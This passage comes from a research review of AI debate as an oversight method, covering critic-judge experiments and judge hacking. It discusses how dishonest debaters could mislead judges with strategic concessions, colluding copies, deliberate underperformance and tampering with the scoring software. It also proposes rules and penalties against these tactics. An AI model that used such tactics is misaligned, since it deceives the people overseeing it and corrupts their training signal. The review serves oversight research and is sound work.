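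With N texts ranked from worst (1) to best (N), the chance that best-of-n picks the text with rank r is (r/N)<sup>n</sup> − ((r − 1)/N)<sup>n</sup>. With 50 texts and n = 10, it picks the best text 18% of the time and one of the top five 65% of the time. Raising n therefore imitates stronger training, and the researchers can raise it for one side at a time.

On ten programming problems, selecting solutions that pleased the judge made them win more often but made them less accurate. An ordinary critic, prompted to attack but not selected for success, removed this effect. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. The pattern varied with the task:

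- On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic, and a rebuttal helped as well.
- On proofs in Lean, the critic helped but the rebuttal lowered accuracy. Giving the generator more room to think worked better than debate.

Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques, instead of one at random, barely changed accuracy on any of the three tasks. Arcadia Alignment calls this result inconclusive because the experiment used only 28 problems and the estimates became noisier as selection became stronger. A follow-up in the discussion of the work found that extra critiques helped when the judge's scores were averaged over them. Choosing the single harshest critique added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal.

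On individual programming problems, a stronger critic sometimes did help, usually by finding an input on which the program failed. One such case is less reassuring, because two critiques calculated different averages for the same network. The program used a formula for the average number of steps that a random walk takes to visit every point of a branching network. An ordinary critique tested the formula on a centre with two neighbours, calculated an average of 6 steps and found that the formula agreed, but the judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A more successful critique calculated 4 steps and said the formula was wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

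The true average is 5 steps. The first step reaches one neighbour, and each attempt to reach the other takes two steps and succeeds half the time, which adds four steps on average. The formula is wrong, but the critique used an incorrect sum to show it. The critique was selected because it convinced the judge, and in this case the judge's conclusion happened to be correct.

A likely reason for the disagreement about fixed critics is that best-of-n works on one problem at a time. A trick that a model would use once in 1,000 attempts has only about a 5% chance of appearing among 50 solutions. During training, a model can find the trick on one problem, be rewarded for it and then use it on all the others. Kenton and colleagues have some evidence that this happens easily. When they cut the training set to a fifth of its size, a generator trained on true answers did much worse on new problems,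 while one trained for the judge's approval declined less. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A fixed critic might therefore withstand the best of 20 solutions but still fail against a generator trained to get past it.

### When the critic knows more than the judge

A critic can help only if it notices things the judge would miss. Elasky and colleagues tested this without any training, using five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. Debate beat open consultancy for three pairs and made no clear difference for the other two. In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution. In the other two, the critic and the judge were about equally good.

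The judge also needed to check the critic's claims. When the small open model gpt-oss-20B judged programs without a critic, it did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31% and otherwise tended to summarise what the debaters had said. The two conditions always failed together in this study, so five pairs are too few to show which matters more.

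Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics problems and found a benefit in five of eight comparisons. The largest gains in accuracy were about 11 percentage points, on logic puzzles. But judges followed the critic too readily. Qwen3.5-35B's recall, the share of cases of a given kind that it labelled correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. This is partly because critics make their mistakes on harder problems. But Elasky and colleagues think the judge was probably accepting the critic's view without checking it, although it was prompted to verify the solution itself.

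Copying the critic is harmless while the critic is usually honest, but a judge that does so would be an easy target for a critic trained to reject everything. In these experiments, the critic was free to agree or disagree, and nothing rewarded it for misleading the judge. Julian Michael, who had worked on the earlier human debates, objected that this was not adversarial debate but "a scaffolded grader". The team accepted that the protocol was not adversarial and said they hoped to train models on both adversarial and non-adversarial games.

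Kenton and colleagues found a related difficulty when they trained a critic on true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when they rewarded it for accuracy, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts were either too inconsistent for the critic to learn from or too hard to change. A better-informed critic may therefore bring little benefit unless the judge improves too.

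### Which strategies did not appear

Most of the tricks that training found were direct appeals to the judge's weaknesses. The other strategies appeared in part or not at all.

| Strategy | What appeared | Could these experiments have shown more? |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated arguments | No reported case | Hardly, because the debates were short and did not split claims into subclaims |
| Burying the crux | Very long critiques before word limits | Only partly, because the judge could read the whole solution |
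| Shifting meanings | Quibbles over ambiguous wording, but no reported switch between two senses | Hardly, because few debaters spoke more than once |
| Steering judge queries | Only when a prompt suggested it | Hardly, because the judge had no fixed number of checks to use up |
| Selective concession | Agreement followed by attack | Only where the critic spoke twice |
| Direct judge hacking | Impersonation, emphatic language, baseless critiques and invented quotations | Yes |

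The steering came from one version of the prompt, in which Google DeepMind told a critic that could find no mistake to direct the judge to the part of the solution that most needed attention. In one debate, the critic asked the judge to examine a correct calculation that the answer did not depend on. The generator replied that the calculation was standard and correct, and even the weakened judge ruled for the generator.

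The absence of obfuscated arguments is very weak evidence that trained debaters would not use them. The judge read a single solution to a problem with a short answer, and the ordinary judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. A critic that doubted an answer could also solve the problem independently. Elasky and colleagues say the concern about obfuscation does not directly apply to their protocol, because the theory behind that concern assumes a different debate structure and particular imbalances in computing power.

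Something like obfuscation could still have gone unnoticed. Google DeepMind's generator could write solutions of any length, and a critic limited to 150 words might have detected that an answer was wrong without being able to locate the error. Kenton and colleagues examined the transcripts with a partly automated review and admit that they do not fully understand which kinds of hacking debate prevents. Guan and Hou trained models on the protocol designed to resist obfuscation, but the models learned too little to test it.

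Also, no one reported collusion, in which the two sides cooperate to deceive the judge. Kenton and colleagues point out that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides are trying to win, and that already misaligned models could easily collude. They hope to avoid this by starting debate training before a model is inclined to collude.

All the experiments that trained a generator against a critic used mathematics problems with known answers. A judge can check a critic's claim by redoing the algebra, as Google DeepMind's judge did for the logarithms. It would have no comparable way to check a claim that a research plan is poorly motivated, so emphatic language might influence its verdict much more.

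## Conceding some points to win the verdict

The critic in the Qwen experiment praised a solution and then attacked it, but a debater can also gain from a concession it never takes back. Honest debaters concede a lot, because much of what an opponent says is true and disputing it wastes the judge's time. A dishonest debater can imitate them for three purposes.

One reason for a dishonest debater to concede a point is to look trustworthy. In the debate about the online shop, debater A could do this by admitting that a comment in the code is out of date.

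A dishonest debater can also concede a claim to keep it from being checked. Suppose B carelessly objects that a large import "can leave old prices in the cache for a moment". A agrees at once, though the old prices actually stay there. Both sides have now accepted B's mild description of the problem, so the debate moves on without anyone checking it.

A debater can also deliberately concede to an opponent who is wrong. B might see line 88 and still tell the judge that the change is safe. B loses the debate by doing this, so it must have a reason other than winning.

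### What a concession does under different rules

| Purpose of the concession | Free-form debate | Recursive debate | Protocols where an unchallenged step stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking trustworthy | Can make the judge believe the debater's other claims | Helps little if the judge can decide the last subclaim directly | Gains nothing if the judge reads only the challenged step |
| Keeping a claim from being checked | The judge can still ask about the claim | The claim drops out of the debate | The claim counts as correct |
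| Letting a wrong opponent win | The judge sees the surrender and may doubt it | The debate ends, or follows a harmless branch | The wrong answer wins, perhaps after a pointless check |

Recursive debate depends on debaters leaving most claims undisputed. B disputed only one of A's three subclaims about the shop and may never have looked at the other two, so a developer who reads the record later should not treat those two as verified.

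Irving and colleagues give an example in which the judge relies heavily on such agreement. Two debaters argue about a proof in category theory, a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. They agree on three statements and dispute whether a fourth follows from them. The judge can check that inference without understanding the terms. But if both debaters accepted a false premise, the judge would approve a valid step in a bad argument. Irving and colleagues also worry about the opposite case, in which both debaters rightly accept a premise that the judge refuses to believe.

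Some rules treat silence as agreement. The judging instructions in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) include the line "Dropped arguments are considered conceded". Irving and colleagues rely on a similar inference in a game where two people, Alice and Bob, argue about whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog. Each may reveal one pixel to the judge. If Alice lies about a pixel's colour, Bob can win by revealing it, so the judge can treat his failure to do so as an admission that she is telling the truth, but only if Bob wants to win.

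Deliberate surrender is hardest to notice in doubly-efficient debate, where B names one step and the judge checks it. B can lose on purpose by naming a step it knows is sound. The judge correctly finds nothing wrong and rules for A, and the transcript looks the same as if B had made an honest mistake.

### How much trust a concession should earn

Suppose a judge starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a debater is honest. Suppose also that honest debaters concede something in 60% of their debates and dishonest ones in 20%. Out of 50 honest debaters, 30 would concede something, and out of 50 dishonest ones, 10 would. A judge who sees a concession should therefore raise the estimate to 30/40, or 75%.

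This works only while dishonest debaters concede less often than honest ones. The last column of the table shows what happens if that changes but the judge still gives 75% after a concession and 33% otherwise.

| How often dishonest debaters concede | Correct trust after a concession | Correct trust after no concession | Average trust that dishonest debaters get from a judge who has not adapted |
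|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75% | 33% | 42% |
| 60% | 50% | 50% | 58% |
| 100% | 37.5% | 100% | 75% |

If dishonest debaters concede a point 60% of the time, as often as honest ones do, a concession carries no information about honesty. The judge still puts the chance that a debater is honest at 75% after each concession. Both groups then average 58%, so the judge can't tell them apart. A dishonest debater that always concedes something averages 75%, which is more trust than an honest one gets.

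Training against a fixed judge would push a model to concede points strategically if the judge rewarded concessions. Kenton and colleagues saw their critic stop conceding, but its only concession was that the solution was right, which lost it votes, whereas admitting a trivial fault loses almost none.

A concession stays informative only if it hurts a dishonest debater more than an honest one. Debater A can admit that a comment is out of date without hurting its case, but it would lose the debate if it admitted that large imports never reach line 93. A judge should therefore credit an admission only to the extent that it damages the debater's own case.

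### Do people reward candour?

For decades, communication researchers have compared one-sided messages, which give only the arguments for a position, with two-sided messages, which also raise the arguments against it. A two-sided message may refute those opposing arguments or merely mention them, and the difference matters.

*Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) summarises Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis, which statistically pooled earlier studies. In 42 studies, messages that refuted the other side were more persuasive than one-sided messages, with an average correlation of 0.08. In 65 studies, messages that mentioned the other side without refuting it were less persuasive than one-sided messages, with a correlation of −0.05.

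Both effects are small. If half of all readers were persuaded, a correlation of 0.08 would mean that the refuting message persuaded about 54% of its readers and the one-sided message 46%. A message that merely mentioned the opposing arguments would persuade about 47.5%, compared with 52.5% for the one-sided message.

Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990), in *Testing a model of message sidedness*, found the same ordering with 17 different messages, and Mike Allen found it again in a 1991 meta-analysis. But the ordering is a poor predictor of how any particular message will do. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, pooled 107 comparisons of both kinds and found an average correlation of −0.002, because the two effects nearly cancel out. They expect 95% of similar studies to find correlations between −0.28 and 0.27. On the same scale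 as before, that range runs from 36% against 64% to almost exactly the reverse.

A message that mentions an opposing argument without refuting it is the closest of these to a concession. On average, such messages backfire, and at least outside advertising, they did not make the source more credible. This is mildly reassuring, but the people who wrote the messages were not trying to find the least harmful thing to admit. Advertisers, who can choose which flaw in a product to mention, have had more success gaining credibility this way. The studies also had no opponent who might have pointed out that the admission was trivial.

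### Disclosing damaging facts first

Lawyers "steal thunder" when they reveal a damaging fact about their own client before the other side can. Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993) tested the tactic on mock jurors in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*. In one experiment, 257 college students read or heard one of three versions of an assault trial, in which the damaging fact about the defendant was left out, raised by the prosecutor, or revealed first by the defence. Revealing it first reduced the harm it did to the defendant.

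Dolnik, Case and Williams found in *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited* that the tactic worked on mock jurors even when lawyers didn't play down the damaging fact as they revealed it. Later research found that people who confess to wrongdoing before someone else exposes them benefit even when they do nothing to repair the harm.

In another mock-jury experiment, early disclosure reduced guilty verdicts only when conditions kept jurors from thinking hard about the case. Those jurors seemed to take the disclosure as a sign of credibility and rely on that instead of the evidence. A judge with only ten minutes to review forty files may do the same.

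The tactic makes sense only for a fact that the opponent will reveal anyway. If A expected B to raise line 88, A could mention it first and call it a known limitation of large imports. A should still lose this debate, because the judge can read the line and see that the change is unsafe. The tactic might well work where the judge has to decide how much a fault matters rather than just confirm that it exists, as in a debate about whether a research plan is good enough to fund.

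### Concessions by language models

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, language models had to talk people into an assigned answer to a reasoning question. The models gave up and accepted the other answer in 8.0% of the conversations in which their assigned answer was false, but in only one of the 1,467 in which it was true. So when a model gave up, its assigned answer was almost certainly false.

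This useful signal may be disappearing. Nearly half of the surrenders concerned a single question, about how fast a sourdough starter grows, and all of them came from GPT-4.5. GPT-5 did not give up in any of its 702 conversations, while the human persuaders gave up in 6.4% of theirs. The researchers had dropped the questions that caused the most surrenders before testing GPT-5, but on the remaining questions GPT-4.5 had still given up in 4.6% of the conversations in which it argued for a false answer. They suggest that GPT-5 is better at following instructions.

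The models also made softer concessions, such as "I get why you'd think that, but...". The odds of such a remark were 1.68 times as high when the model was arguing for a falsehood. These remarks did not appear to help. Conversations that contained one were less likely to end in persuasion, but this link disappeared once the researchers controlled for other features of the conversation, such as whether the person had openly disagreed.

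Models often concede by mistake. When Elasky and colleagues' critic models were wrong, they had usually endorsed a bad solution rather than invented a fault in a good one. A judge that follows the critic too readily will accept those bad solutions too.

*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) describes five copies of a small model discussing a mathematics problem without a judge. More of them favoured the wrong answer after the discussion than before it. Throughout that test, wrong answers came with longer explanations, which the researchers suspect crowded out the right answer.

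None of this shows whether selective concession wins AI debates. Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would compare the verdicts when a debater defends the same false answer with and without a planned admission. The best evidence that a model can discover the tactic in training is still the critic in the Qwen experiment.

### When two copies protect each other

The two debaters are usually copies of one model, so they might tacitly agree not to expose each other's lies. The main defence against this is the zero-sum reward.

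Suppose the winner of each debate gains one point and the loser loses one. If two copies of the debater take turns lying and let each other's lies pass, each wins half of its debates and averages zero. A copy that exposes the other's lie gains a point instead of losing one. The two scores always add up to zero, so no agreement can raise both averages.

Irving and colleagues point out that in a series of zero-sum games, a debater does at least as well by playing each game separately, so it has no reason to accept an offer like "let me off now and I will let you off next time."

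Irving and colleagues warn against rewarding both debaters when both are honest. The judge can reward only what looks like honesty, so two copies of the same debater that told consistent lies would both be rewarded. The same danger would arise if developers based a training reward on the format of Elasky and colleagues, in which both sides can win. A critic could then be rewarded for endorsing wrong answers that the judge was likely to accept.

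Zero-sum reward gives a copy a reason to betray its partner only if the copy is trying to raise its own score. A model that adds both scores together always gets zero, so protecting its partner doesn't lower its total. A model that aims to get a wrong answer accepted for some other purpose may accept losing the debate.

Training can break up such an agreement only if a copy sometimes exposes its partner, because training can reinforce only behavior that occurs. If a copy does this in one debate out of 100, a run of 10,000 debates contains about 100 betrayals, and training reinforces each of them. Irving and colleagues also consider a debater capable enough to tamper with the software so that both sides win every time. Its opponent could win by reporting the attempt, but it too may choose not to.

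There is even less evidence about collusion than about concession. Brown, Kirch and colleagues studied debaters that deliberately underperform on chosen topics. They ruled out collusion as the explanation because the debaters agreed with each other less on those topics than on others.

### Rules against false concessions

The researchers behind the Qwen experiment suggested having both sides write their final statements at the same time, which would stop a critic from waiting to see the last defence before it attacks. Irving and colleagues note that simultaneous statements may make the game noisier or harder to learn. This format also would not fully solve the problem of false agreement, because if the critic has so far called the solution correct, the generator still has no objection to answer in its final statement.

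A commitment rule would deal with that more directly. In Elasky and colleagues' setup, the critic must choose whether it agrees before anyone makes a speech, and it cannot switch sides afterwards. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* takes a milder approach, instructing the judge to discount late replies to early arguments and to think less of a debater that contradicts itself. Under a strict commitment, however, a critic that notices a real mistake late can no longer report it.

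Developers could also reward a debater for exposing a false concession. Irving and colleagues suggest telling judges to punish misleading behaviour once the opponent has revealed it, even if the debate then leaves the original question unanswered. The reward should be deducted from the offender's score. Otherwise, two copies of the same debater could both gain points by staging false concessions and exposing each other. The reward would also encourage false accusations, which trained critics already make readily.

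If both debaters are hiding the same thing, neither will claim that reward, so the judge has to check some of the agreed claims at random. A few checks will usually miss a single false claim, but a large enough penalty can still deter debaters from trying the trick. Suppose a debater gains one point whenever a false claim goes undetected, and the judge checks a tenth of the claims that both sides accept. The trick then loses points on average if the penalty for being caught exceeds nine points. If the judge recognises only half of the false claims it checks, the penalty has to exceed 19 points.

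Penalties that large also fall on honest debaters. Suppose an honest debater accepts 100 claims in a debate and is wrong about one of them. If the judge checks a tenth of the claims and the penalty is nine points, the debater loses 0.9 points per debate on average, nearly as much as a lie would gain. It would soon learn to dispute claims it believes, and the debates would become longer. A smaller penalty would avoid this, but the judge would have to check more claims to make up for it.
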